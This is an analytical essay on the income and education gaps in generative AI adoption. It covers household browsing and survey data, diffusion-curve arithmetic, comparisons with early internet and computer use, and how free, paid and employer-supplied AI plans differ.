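Surveys depend on people's memory and honesty. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) instead uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The records come from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences and offers households free software and similar rewards for installing a program that tracks their browsing.

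By the end of 2024, 13.3% of low-income households, 14.3% of middle-income households and 20.3% of high-income households had visited ChatGPT at least once. A year earlier, the figures were 7.1%, 8.1% and 12.0%. Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide, and the gap between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points. But the ratio of high-income to low-income use fell from 1.7 to 1.5, because use grew proportionally faster among low-income households, from a lower base.

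All these rates understate AI use because the records cover only ChatGPT use on home computers. If poorer households rely more on phones, leaving phones out makes the income gap look bigger than it is. Leaving out work computers would make the gap look smaller, since AI use on them is most common among professionals.

Blank and colleagues also wanted to know what ChatGPT changed in people's lives. Simply comparing users with non-users would not work. Someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the one causing the other. They got round this in three steps:

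1. They had a language model list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites, judge which of these ChatGPT could help with, and label each site as productive, leisure or mixed. Productive sites included those for shopping, education and job hunting.
2. For each household, they calculated "exposure", the share of its browsing time in 2021 that went to sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five activities. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so it can't have influenced this share.
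3. They compared browsing in 2024 with browsing in 2022 among 42,886 households, matching them on income, age and metropolitan area, to see whether households with more exposure changed differently.

Nearly tripling exposure (an increase of one log unit) raised the share of households that had used ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised time on leisure sites by about 3% (0.029 log units) and left time on productive sites unchanged. If all the extra leisure browsing came from households that took up ChatGPT because of their exposure, each of them must have increased its leisure browsing by about 1.5 log units (0.029 / 0.019), to about four and a half times its previous level.

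An effect that large is hard to believe, and the estimate is very imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.029 alone allows anything from about 10% more leisure browsing to nearly twenty times as much. Exposed households may also have changed for other reasons. The most exposed sites include Quizlet and other homework services, and a teenager who finished school between 2022 and 2024 would probably have swapped homework for videos anyway. Blank and colleagues adjust for the types of sites each household visited, which should remove some of this problem but perhaps not all.

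Blank and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT helped people finish chores faster and that people spent the time saved on entertainment. This fits the finding that people mostly opened ChatGPT around visits to productive sites. Using a model of how households divide their time, they estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. This estimate depends heavily on the model because the records don't include what people achieved.

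In an article from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, Blank notes that households don't seem to have spent the extra time learning new skills. If so, richer households mostly gained comfort, which may not lead to higher earnings later. But the records don't cover what people did away from the screen.

### Job tasks, cost, awareness and choice

There are at least four possible reasons why use rises with income and education: better-off people may have more work that AI can do, find it easier to afford, know more about it, or object to it less. Bick and colleagues have a simple model that is useful for thinking about them. A worker *i* uses AI for a task *t* if the gain in productivity is greater than the cost of adopting it:

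*g*ₜ > *μ*ₜ + *ξ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

The gain, *g*, depends on the task. The barriers to using AI, which need not be financial, have three parts. *μ* is an obstacle that everyone doing the task faces, such as confidential data. *ξ* reflects the person's own characteristics, including skills, beliefs and past experience with AI. *ε* covers factors specific to that person doing that task.

AI use clearly depends a lot on job tasks. Workers use AI most often for tasks such as reading technical documents and preparing research reports, at around 61%, while nobody in the survey used it for driving trucks. Bick and colleagues found that researchers' predictions of which occupations AI can help account for 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the set of predictions.

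That leaves at least 47% unexplained. Clerical workers use AI much less than predicted. The gap is especially large for receptionists, even though much of their work consists of handling messages and information. Bick and colleagues suggest that such workers may have modest technical skills or face rules on privacy and compliance. Occupations that use AI more than predicted tend to offer a lot of autonomy. A chief executive can try a chatbot without the permission a receptionist may need, so rank accounts for part of what looks like a difference in tasks.

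Tasks at work may also affect use at home. Bick and colleagues found that people whose workplaces led them to adopt AI were more likely to use it outside work too, perhaps because they only have to learn it once. Differences in what households do online explain only 2% to 8% of the income gap, according to an earlier version of the browsing study (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025). High-income households spent 11.2% of their browsing time on the sites most exposed to ChatGPT, and low-income households spent 10.0%.

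Cost seems an unlikely reason for never having tried a chatbot, because the main ones have free plans. It could still matter indirectly, if people can't afford to fix a laptop or buy more data, and it affects which service people get. There is little direct evidence. Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, but cost was not one of them.

Among the reasons Pew asked about, non-users of chatbots cited attitudes more often than lack of knowledge. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use a chatbot.

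Awareness of chatbots still differs by income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing about them, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. Among those who had heard at least a little, about 51% of the lower-income group and 69% of the upper-income group used one. If everyone knew about chatbots, and the newly informed used them at the same rate as others in their income group, the gap in use would shrink from 25 points to about 18. Awareness can therefore explain at most about 30% of the gap. The true figure is probably lower, because hearing about chatbots doesn't necessarily persuade people to use them. Ford and Ford cite a study of 100,000 Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which telling people what AI could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it.

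The last explanation is that some people choose not to use AI. Ford and Ford found that 32.4% of the 2,062 non-users who answered yes or no had actively opted out. Another 583 non-users were unsure or did not answer. If none of them had opted out, the share among all non-users would be about a quarter. Among non-users, women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, teleworkers were 10 points more likely than others, and Asian people were 35 points less likely than White people.

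Non-users opt out at about the same rate across incomes, so opting out adds to the income gap only because poor people are more likely to be non-users. Opting out is also narrower than lack of interest, since it excludes people who have never seen a reason to try a chatbot. They may be just as hard to persuade. About seven in ten non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year.

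The four explanations overlap too much to divide the gap between them. A warehouse worker may have no interest in AI because her job doesn't call for it, and may have heard little about it because her colleagues don't use it. On present evidence, jobs seem to be the most important of the four, both directly and through what people learn at work. Income may also have its own effect, but none of the surveys described here can isolate it because none analyzes detailed occupation, income and wealth together.

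### Why surveys disagree on levels

Estimates of how many Americans use AI range from 16% to 62%, and most of the disagreement comes from the questions.

| Source and date | Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, late 2024 | Households | Ever visited ChatGPT on a home computer | 16% |
| Ford and Ford, June 2025 | Households | Any AI tool in the past two months | 57% |
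| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | All adults | Uses chatbots | 49% |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Employed adults | Chatbots for tasks at work | 38% |
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | Workers | AI for any of 11 tasks on the job | 55% |
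| Gallup, August 2026 | Employees | AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% |

The surveys' different age limits explain about half of the gap between 49% and 62%. Only 23% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots, and excluding them raises Pew's figure to roughly 56%. The rest of the gap could come from the three months between the surveys, or from the wider term "generative AI", which includes image generators.

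Estimates of AI use at work depend even more on how surveys define AI. The Census Bureau counted voice recognition and machine learning as AI and then read out specific tasks, which reminds people of uses they might have forgotten. Bick and colleagues asked a single question about generative AI and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software. In Pew's survey, for example, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, more than the share who use chatbots.

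Some people may also hide their use, particularly if they think it looks like cheating. Surveys that ask similar questions also get somewhat different results. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports another study involving Gallup in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, compared with the 32% in Gallup's regular poll who use it a few times a week or more. A four-point difference between two surveys is therefore weak evidence of real change. The income gap in adoption is several times larger and appears in the Census data, Pew's data and the browsing records.

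## Whether the gap in use will close as AI spreads

Predictions about the gap in AI use largely repeat an argument from the early years of the internet. In *Understanding the Digital Divide*, a chapter of her 2001 book, Norris described three camps. Optimists hoped the internet would reduce inequality between the "information-rich and -poor", pessimists feared it would increase that inequality, and sceptics thought technology would adapt to society and do little to change it.

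Norris also set out two models of how a technology spreads, which *Measuring the Dynamics of Information Societies* (Dolničar, Prevodnik and Vehovar, 2014) explains. In the normalisation model, poorer groups start later but eventually reach the same level of use as everyone else. In the stratification model, they usually start later and stop at a lower level, so part of the gap is permanent.

In *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, Van Dijk and Hacker (2003) expected the gap in computer ownership to mostly close, if only because everyone in richer households would eventually have a computer. But they expected gaps in skill and in the kind of use to grow.

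### Why the gap widens before it narrows

Most technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. A common formula for the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *k* × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *p* is the share of a group that uses the technology in year *t*, *k* is the speed at which it spreads, and *t*₀ is the year in which half the group uses it. If a richer and a poorer group have the same *k*, but the poorer group reaches the halfway mark later, the logarithm of the odds ratio between them is *k* multiplied by the delay. Both the odds ratio and the delay therefore stay constant over time.

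The table shows an odds ratio of 5, and the odds of use in each group grow 2.24-fold a year, so the delay between the groups is two years.

| Years from start | Poorer group | Richer group | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 21% | 16 |
| 2.7 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| 3.1 | 39% | 76% | 37 |
| 5.4 | 80% | 95% | 15 |

The gap in use more than doubles to 38 percentage points, the largest possible at this odds ratio. It then falls back to about where it began, although the poorer group is two years behind throughout.

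The gap in AI use between the richest and poorest American households was 37 percentage points in June 2025, just past its peak. If the odds ratio stays at 5 and AI keeps spreading, the percentage-point gap will fall, and a government could take credit for closing the divide even if it had done nothing.

The same arithmetic can make the gap in the early years look worse than it is. It explains the widening income gap in the American browsing records, where the odds ratio fell slightly during 2024, but not the widening gap between developed and developing countries, where the odds ratio rose.

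Normalisation and stratification look alike for much of a technology's spread. DiMaggio and Cohen point out in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* that we can't tell whether an inequality is temporary without a model of how the technology is spreading. Dolničar and colleagues faced this problem when they compared household internet access in Slovenia and Denmark. The gap grew from 2 percentage points in 1996 to 26.5 in 2004, then fell to 20 by 2009. Between 2004 and 2009 Slovenia also gained on Denmark in relative terms, but its lag kept growing, from under four years to more than six.

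Dolničar and colleagues projected two scenarios from these figures. In one, Slovenia levelled off at 75% and Denmark at 95% by 2020. In the other, both countries reached 100% by 2030. They thought the first more likely, but the data fitted both.

In *The Evolution of the Digital Divide*, Van Dijk describes two tipping points as a rule of thumb. The first comes when 20% to 25% of the population is connected, which is enough to make others want to join. Richer and younger people respond first, so the gap widens. The second comes at around two-thirds, when the leading groups have few non-users left and the others start to catch up. By his account, developed countries passed the second point for computers and the internet between 2000 and 2005, and physical access there followed the normalisation model. The pattern in poorer countries was closer to the stratification model.

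The United States may be near the second point for AI, since 62% of adults under 65 used it in May 2026. But the two-thirds figure is rough. If two groups of equal size follow the curves above, the gap starts to narrow once overall use passes 50%.

### AI in 2025 and the internet at the same level of use

If gaps depend so much on how far a technology has spread, the fairest way to compare two technologies is at the same level of overall use. Watanabe did this for generative AI and the internet, using Eurostat's surveys of people aged 16 to 74. His method has three steps, shown here for Spain:

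1. Take the share of people who used generative AI in the last three months in 2025. In Spain it was 37.9%.
2. Find the year in which internet use was closest to that share, and drop the country if no year comes within 5 points. For Spain the year is 2003, when 36.6% were online.
3. Compare people with high education (a completed course beyond secondary school) and low education (lower secondary school at most). For AI, the Spanish rates were 50.6% and 20.2%. For the internet in 2003, they were 71.2% and 14.9%.

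In Spain, the gap in use by education was 30 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. The odds ratios differ even more, at about 4 for AI and 14 for the internet.

Spain is typical of the 16 countries that Watanabe could match. Their median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The gap in points was smaller for AI in every country except North Macedonia, where the two gaps were almost identical. The ratio was also smaller for AI in 13 of the 16 countries, with medians of about 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet.

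The other 19 countries had no suitable year. In 18 of them, internet use was already too far above the 2025 level of AI use in the first year with complete data. Ireland had years above and below that level, but none close enough. The missing countries include Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and all the Nordic countries in the data, so the result covers mostly southern and eastern Europe and is weak evidence about the places where the internet spread early.

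Students also complicate the comparison, because those still at school count as having low education. In Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, as in Czechia, the low-education group used AI more than the population as a whole. But students used the internet at about the same rate in the matched years, with a median share of 85.7%, compared with 85.5% for AI in 2025. They could still shrink the AI gap if they now make up more of the low-education group, which seems likely as older people who left school early die.

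Watanabe's best check on this compares the two technologies only among people aged 25 to 54, which excludes most students. The AI gap was still smaller in all 12 countries that could be matched, by a median of 21.7 points. Among people aged 55 to 74, it was smaller in all 18, by 19.9 points. Students therefore don't explain most of the difference.

The growing share of graduates in the population is a more serious problem. If 71% of graduates and 31% of everyone else use a technology, overall use is 37% when graduates are 15% of the population, but 45% when they are 35%. A country with more graduates therefore reaches 37% at an earlier stage, when smaller shares of both groups use the technology. Europe has many more graduates now than in 2003, so matching AI and the internet on overall use probably compares an earlier stage of AI adoption with a later stage of internet adoption.

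Watanabe tried to correct for this in two ways. Matching on use among people with medium education cut the median difference from 27.6 points to 10.0. Adjusting the internet figures to today's mix of education cut it to 11.5. These checks could match only eight and seven countries respectively, and they were partly different countries, so it is unclear how much of the original difference comes from the extra graduates. The estimate that the gap has halved is the most favourable one.

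The result for ratios is weaker still. Watanabe repeated the comparison without the five countries whose matched year was the first in their internet data. The ratio was then smaller for AI in 9 of 11 countries, which is too few to rule out chance. Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is very small, as in Romania, where 1.7% of people with low education were online in 2006.

AI's smaller gap is probably not just a result of arriving after people had learned to use computers. Internet banking also came after the internet, but Watanabe found no clear difference between their gaps in percentage points, and the gap measured as a ratio was larger for banking in 12 of 15 countries. AI's gap may be smaller partly because chatbots accept ordinary language and don't require people to trust a website with their savings.

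### The comparison with the personal computer

American evidence seems to point the other way. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed about 10,000 adults under 65 in August and November 2024. They copied the wording of a 1984 government survey that asked workers whether they used a computer for their job, and put the two sets of answers side by side:

| Education of workers | Generative AI at work, 2024 | Computer at work, 1984 |
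|---|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |

The odds ratio between the top and bottom rows is about 3 in both years, so the education gap in AI use at work looks much like the one for early personal computers.

Bick and colleagues chose 1984 and 2024 based on time since launch, when the IBM PC was three years old and ChatGPT was two. This method mixes up how fast a technology spreads with how unequally it spreads. Suppose two technologies each have an odds ratio of 5 between two equally large groups, but two years after launch one has reached 20% of people and the other 40%. The gap between the groups is then 23 percentage points for the slower technology and 36 for the faster one. The faster one looks more unequal only because more people use it.

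This would matter a lot for use outside work, where 34% of Americans used generative AI after two years and only 5% used a computer after three. It hardly matters for the table, because nearly the same share of workers used generative AI in 2024 (about 27%) as used a computer in 1984 (25%).

Most of the disagreement with Watanabe must therefore have other causes. He compared AI with the internet, in Europe, and included retired people and students. Bick and colleagues compared it with the computer, in the United States, and looked at workers, whose use depends on their jobs. Office workers had a use for computers in 1984 and have one for AI now, while cleaners had no use for either in their work. Both findings can be true, because AI may be spreading more equally than the internet did among adults in general, and about as unequally as the computer did at work.

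### The case for optimism

Someone who expects the gap to close could argue as follows:

1. AI use will keep growing until nearly everyone in the richer groups uses it.
2. Poorer and less educated people will follow the same curve and will not stop at a lower level.
3. They will not be far behind, because chatbots are cheap and easy to use.
4. So the gap in use will almost disappear within years, not decades.

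AI use seems very likely to keep growing, at least in the United States. Bick and colleagues found that 39.6% of adults under 65 used generative AI in late 2024, compared with 62% in May 2026.

The claim about delay is also fairly strong. Computers required expensive hardware and the internet required a modem and a contract with a provider, but most chatbots have a free version. AI use is also growing fast, and at a given odds ratio, doubling the speed of the adoption curve halves the delay. However, people made a similar argument about the price of internet access, and Van Dijk and Hacker noted that "free" access often came with monthly fees, long contracts, poor service or the sale of personal data.

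The weakest premise is that use will eventually reach the same level among poorer people as among richer people. If everyone in the United States who has opted out of AI never joined and everyone else did, use would level off at about 80% among the poorest households and 92% among the richest. This permanent gap of 12 points would be a mild form of stratification.

The history of the internet suggests that most, but not all, refusals to use a new technology are temporary. By 2011 only 9% of Dutch people were offline, according to van Dijk, and 7% of those were willing ever to go online. Nearly half of the reasons they gave were a lack of interest.

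Use at work may level off much earlier than use in general, because warehouse workers, for example, don't have reports to write, and lower prices won't change that. Computers took a long time to reach most people for similar reasons, and also because of their cost. About 20% of American adults used one in 1984 and 70% in 2003, so adoption that follows an S-curve can take decades.

In rich countries, the gap in who has ever used AI will probably shrink a lot over the next few years, but a gap in regular use at work could easily last longer.

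### Equal use, unequal quality

The main objection to this optimism is that the inequality that matters could remain even if adoption evens out. Two groups can both reach 95% adoption while one has a better service and does more valuable things with it.

Van Dijk and Hacker made a version of this objection to the S-curve. The curve rests on the assumption that the last people to adopt a technology get the same thing as the first, which is roughly true of a radio. But a computer in 2000 was very different from one in 1990, and by the time poorer households had dial-up internet, richer ones were moving to broadband. The old divides reappeared in broadband, although in a milder form. On an S-curve of AI adoption, someone who first tries a free chatbot in 2028 will count the same as an early user who by then has AI agents doing her paperwork.

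There is some evidence from home computers that richer and poorer people use the same technology differently. Among Americans who used a computer at home in 1997, 69% of those with family incomes below $25,000 used it for word processing, not far below the 76% of those with incomes above $75,000. But only 23% of the poorer group used it to work from home, compared with 45% of the richer group. The poorer group was more likely to play games.

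A later, even clearer example comes from the Netherlands. Van Dijk reports that by 2010, people with low education spent more leisure time online than people with high education, 3.2 hours a day against 2.6. But the less educated group used fewer applications, and used only chat and online games significantly more. The divide would have seemed to reverse if measured only by time online. In *Usage Gaps*, an extract from his book *The Deepening Divide*, van Dijk predicts that such differences may grow even as gaps in access partly disappear.

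The evidence for that prediction is weaker than the evidence that the differences exist. Van Dijk and Hacker admitted in 2003 that they had no data over time to prove it. Researchers at a Dutch government planning agency had concluded from a 1998 survey that differences in skill and use were smaller than differences in ownership, and that income mattered much less once people had a computer. Van Dijk and Hacker called this premature because a single survey can't show a trend, but the same criticism applies to their own evidence. In 2010, kinds of use in the Netherlands differed more by age and gender than by education.

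The objection may be stronger for AI than it was for the internet, because free and paid AI services can give different answers to the same question, whereas cheap and expensive internet connections led to the same websites. But income differences among new subscribers to paid AI have been falling.

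## What money buys: free plans, paid plans and AI supplied by employers

ChatGPT's free plan got a lot better for ordinary questions in 2026. OpenAI dropped the daily limit on text messages in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*, and made a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default. Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors, presumably compared with the model it replaced. Customers who pay $20 a month or more get a stronger model, more reasoning time, more use of AI agents and no advertising.

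### What each plan includes

Providers change their plans every few weeks. In late November and early December 2026, ChatGPT's personal plans were as follows:

| Plan | Monthly price | Model in ordinary chat | Agents for longer tasks | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Coding only, with a mid-range model | In some countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Same as Free | In tests |
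| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol, with up to "High" reasoning | Yes, with some use of GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol with the longest reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra | Yes, with much more use of GPT-6 Astra | None |

Free users can't choose GPT-6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Their answers come from Luna, even when they use the "Think" button for harder questions. The same is true of Go, the $8-a-month plan. The main benefits listed in OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* are higher limits on image generation, file uploads and data analysis. Someone who can afford $8 a month but not $20 can therefore use these tools more, but still gets answers from the free model.

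According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, the free plan also has separate limits on uploads, so a tenant who wants a long agreement checked could still reach a limit. OpenAI defended its plan to introduce ads by saying they would help keep ChatGPT free or cheap, and promised that Plus and the more expensive plans would stay ad-free.

Agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as building a website or sorting through a folder of documents. They use far more computing power than chat, so providers ration them. OpenAI estimates that in its agent tools, a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages every five hours to GPT-6 Astra, a top model, or between 350 and 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna, a small one. Pro subscribers have no five-hour limit. Those on the $500 plan can also use a faster version of Astra, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

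Free users of Anthropic's Claude get its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, but not the more capable Opus, the research tool or the coding agent. The Pro plan includes all three. Only the more expensive Max and Ultra plans include Fable, Anthropic's best model, as standard, and their subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Pro subscribers must buy separate credits to use it.

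For part of the summer of 2026, subscribers to Anthropic's $20 Pro plan could use Fable, the company's best model, at no extra cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that Anthropic ended this in July, after admitting that demand had been hard to manage. Pro subscribers received a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay the same rates as software developers to use the model. Within about a month of this change, OpenAI gave its free users a better model than they had before.

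Google bases its limits on computing power. According to Google, its AI Pro plan allows four times as much use of the chatbot Gemini as the free plan, and AI Ultra allows 20 or 80 times as much, depending on the subscription. Plans can also differ in how much text the model can process at once, which providers measure in tokens of about three-quarters of an English word each. In spring 2026, Google gave free users 32,000 tokens and Pro and Ultra subscribers a million, which it equated with 1,500 pages. At that rate, free users had about 48 pages, enough for a tenancy agreement but not for a thick medical file.

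### Why more tokens can buy better answers

Before answering, a model can write out a long chain of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. This uses tokens. So does letting an agent attempt the same task several times, which can help a lot when the task is hard.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a difficult bug in a program, and an automatic test shows whether the fix works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

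1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

If one attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten independent attempts and 98.5% with forty. On an easy task with a 95% success rate, a second attempt raises the chance to 99.75%, so paying for more attempts adds little. Subscribers will therefore often get much better answers than free users to hard questions, but equally good answers to easy ones.

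The formula overstates the usual benefit of heavy spending. A model that misinterprets a problem will tend to make the same mistake on each attempt, and few everyday questions come with a way to check the answers. Someone who asks forty times whether to accept a legal settlement can't tell which of the forty answers is right. OpenAI warns that higher reasoning effort does not always improve the result and cannot make up for a missing file. It also notes that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort, so access to a better model may matter more than extra tokens.

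Repeated attempts with the best models quickly become expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes, a hundred times its rates for GPT-6 Luna. A task that requires reading 200,000 tokens and writing 50,000 costs $4.50 with Astra and 4.5 cents with Luna. Ten attempts with Astra cost $45, more than the price of two months of ChatGPT Plus.

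### What a subscription takes out of an income

According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month. That is six times as large a share of income for someone earning $25,000 a year as for someone earning $150,000.

| Monthly price | Cost per year | Share of a $25,000 income | Share of a $150,000 income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $96 | 0.38% | 0.06% |
| $20 | $240 | 0.96% | 0.16% |
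| $100 | $1,200 | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| $200 | $2,400 | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| $500 | $6,000 | 24% | 4% |

A $20 plan costs less than 1% of even the lower income, but most of a low income goes on rent, food and transport. If someone has $150 a month left after paying for these, the $20 plan takes 13% of it, and the $200 plan costs more than they have left.

Income would affect who subscribes even if everyone could spare the money, because the same amount of saved time is worth more to someone with a higher wage. A full-time worker on $150,000 earns about $72 an hour, so a $20 monthly plan is worth buying if it saves 17 minutes a month. A worker on $25,000 earns about $12 an hour, so the plan has to save an hour and forty minutes.

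Poorer customers may also pay more for the same plan. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* lists Claude Pro at $17 a month, while Notebookcheck lists it at $20. The lower price is presumably for people who pay for a year in advance, about $200 at once.

Even the cheapest paid plan is expensive in poor countries. OpenAI sells its Go plan wherever ChatGPT is available. If the average income is $100 a month, the plan's $8 monthly price is 8% of that income, four times the UN's affordability target for basic broadband, and the customer still has to pay for data.

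### Who pays

Most people don't pay for AI. In Britain, about one adult in 20 has a personal subscription, according to a study of anonymised bank and card transactions by researchers at Warwick and Imperial Business School, described in the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* (November 2026). The number of subscribers has roughly doubled each year. The top fifth of earners are almost twice as likely to subscribe as the bottom fifth.

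Age probably hides part of the effect of income. People under 30 are five times as likely to pay for AI as people over 60, and young workers tend to earn less than middle-aged ones. Comparing people of the same age might therefore show a larger gap between high and low earners.

Early subscribers to paid AI plans earned 70% more than the average worker, but recent subscribers earn only 30% more. This is good evidence that paid AI is reaching people further down the pay scale, though the figures don't cover who cancels or how much each person spends.

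Spending may be moving the other way. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Claude's share of British subscription spending rose from 7% to 29%, partly because people in technical and professional jobs took up its more expensive plans. The market is worth about £1 billion a year. Spread over one in 20 adults, very roughly 2.7 million people, that is about £30 a month each. A $20 plan costs much less, so many subscribers must have a more expensive plan or more than one service. The quality of what subscribers buy could become less equal even as their incomes become more equal.

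American banks report lower figures. PNC Bank found that about 2% of US households pay for generative AI, that many of these households have high incomes, and that the vast majority spend $20 a month. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) puts the share at around 3% of Bank of America's customer households. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026), written for the American public radio network NPR, gives a figure of 3% of all households.

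The banks' growth figures also differ. PNC's figure rose by about 155% in a year, while the number of paying households at Bank of America was 38% above its 2024 average. The banks' data may miss some payments made through Apple's and Google's app stores. The British researchers added an estimate for these payments, which could be one reason their figure is higher.

Cost can't be the only reason so few people pay for AI. PNC economist Brian LeBlanc told CBS News that about a quarter of US consumers pay for streaming, and many streaming services cost nearly as much as a $20 AI plan. About 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps, more than twice the share that pay for AI. Many people presumably find the free version good enough or don't want AI at all.

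Median spending on AI grew fastest in February 2026 among households earning $75,000 to $125,000, which Bowley and Wadford see as a sign that paid AI is spreading beyond the rich. But one month is weak evidence, and growth in median spending doesn't show how many middle-income households subscribe.

Consumer Edge, a company that analyses card payments, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It found that the gap between the highest and lowest income groups had nearly doubled in a year. The rates in this table follow from the gaps and the growth it reported:

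| | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholders earning $150,000 or more | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Cardholders earning under $40,000 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Point gap | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Every income group roughly doubled its rate, so the gap between groups widened only in percentage points. The ratio between their rates fell slightly, though the figures are too rounded to be sure the fall is real. The British and American data are therefore consistent. In both countries paid AI is spreading at all income levels, but only the British data clearly show new customers becoming more like the rest of the population.

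The American ratio is also close to 1.95, the ratio between the richest and poorest households for any use of AI in the Census Bureau's survey. If the two can be compared, poorer AI users are nearly as likely to pay for it as richer ones. The comparison is very rough, because the dates and income bands differ and the payment data leave out people without a bank card. But it suggests that the income gap in subscriptions comes mostly from who uses AI at all.

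### Which services richer people use

In March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI, working with Ipsos, surveyed about 5,000 American adults on which AI services they had used in the past week. It then looked up the household incomes of each service's users.

| Service | Users in households above $100,000 | Users in households below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.8% | 6.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 63.7% | 14.6% |
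| ChatGPT | 60.3% | 17.2% |
| Grok | 56.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemini | 55.9% | 19.6% |
| Meta AI | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| All US adults | 50% | 24% |

Half of adults live in households above $100,000, but 79.8% of Claude users do, so people in the richer half are about four times as likely to use Claude as people in the poorer half. The ratio is 1.5 for ChatGPT and 0.6 for Meta AI, so Meta AI is more popular among the less well off. The Claude percentage comes from only 201 users, but even the bottom of its margin of error, 75%, is well above the percentage for any other major service. The estimate for all adults comes from a 2024 Census survey, and incomes have risen since then, so the ratios are probably all slightly too high.

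Prices can't explain much of this, because all six services have free versions. Meta puts its assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where people come across it without looking for it. Many people get Copilot with the Microsoft software they use at work, and Claude is popular with programmers, who are well paid. The survey counted users of each service regardless of plan, so it can't show whether poorer users of Meta AI get worse answers than free users of Claude.

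### AI supplied by employers

The payment data leave out spending by employers, who can spend far more on one person's AI than most households could. Uber used up its annual AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and then capped spending at $1,500 a month for each employee, according to Fortune (2026). That cap is $18,000 a year, or 72% of a $25,000 income. Most employees probably spend much less. But Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that his team spends far more on computing than on its employees.

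Even an ordinary business subscription can be better than what most individuals buy. OpenAI includes GPT-6 Pro, the version of Astra used in ordinary chat, in its business plans, while an individual needs at least the $100 plan to get it. Business customers also get more privacy by default. Anthropic does not train its models on their conversations unless they agree, whereas individuals have to opt out, even on the most expensive personal plan.

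People with employer-provided AI use it more for work. Epoch AI found that 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% of those whose employer provided one. The subscription may not have caused the difference, because employers are more likely to buy AI for people whose work it suits, and some of those people would otherwise have bought it themselves.

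In July 2026, Epoch AI surveyed 1,103 employed Americans and asked the 469 who had used AI for work in the past week who paid for it. It divided them into five occupation groups, from computing, engineering and science to trades and transport. The smallest group had only 49 people. A result of 50% for that group would have a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the survey can detect only large differences between occupations.

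Surveys that question only AI users miss people who have no AI at work. If a company gave AI to its ten managers but not to its ninety cleaners, and only the managers used AI, such a survey would find that 100% of the company's AI users get it from their employer. To measure class differences in supply, a survey would have to ask all workers, including those who never use AI, what their employer offers.

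AI use also differs by job rank. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), which used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees, found that a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently in early 2026, compared with a little over 20% of employees who don't manage anyone. This gap in use may partly reflect what each group's employer pays for.

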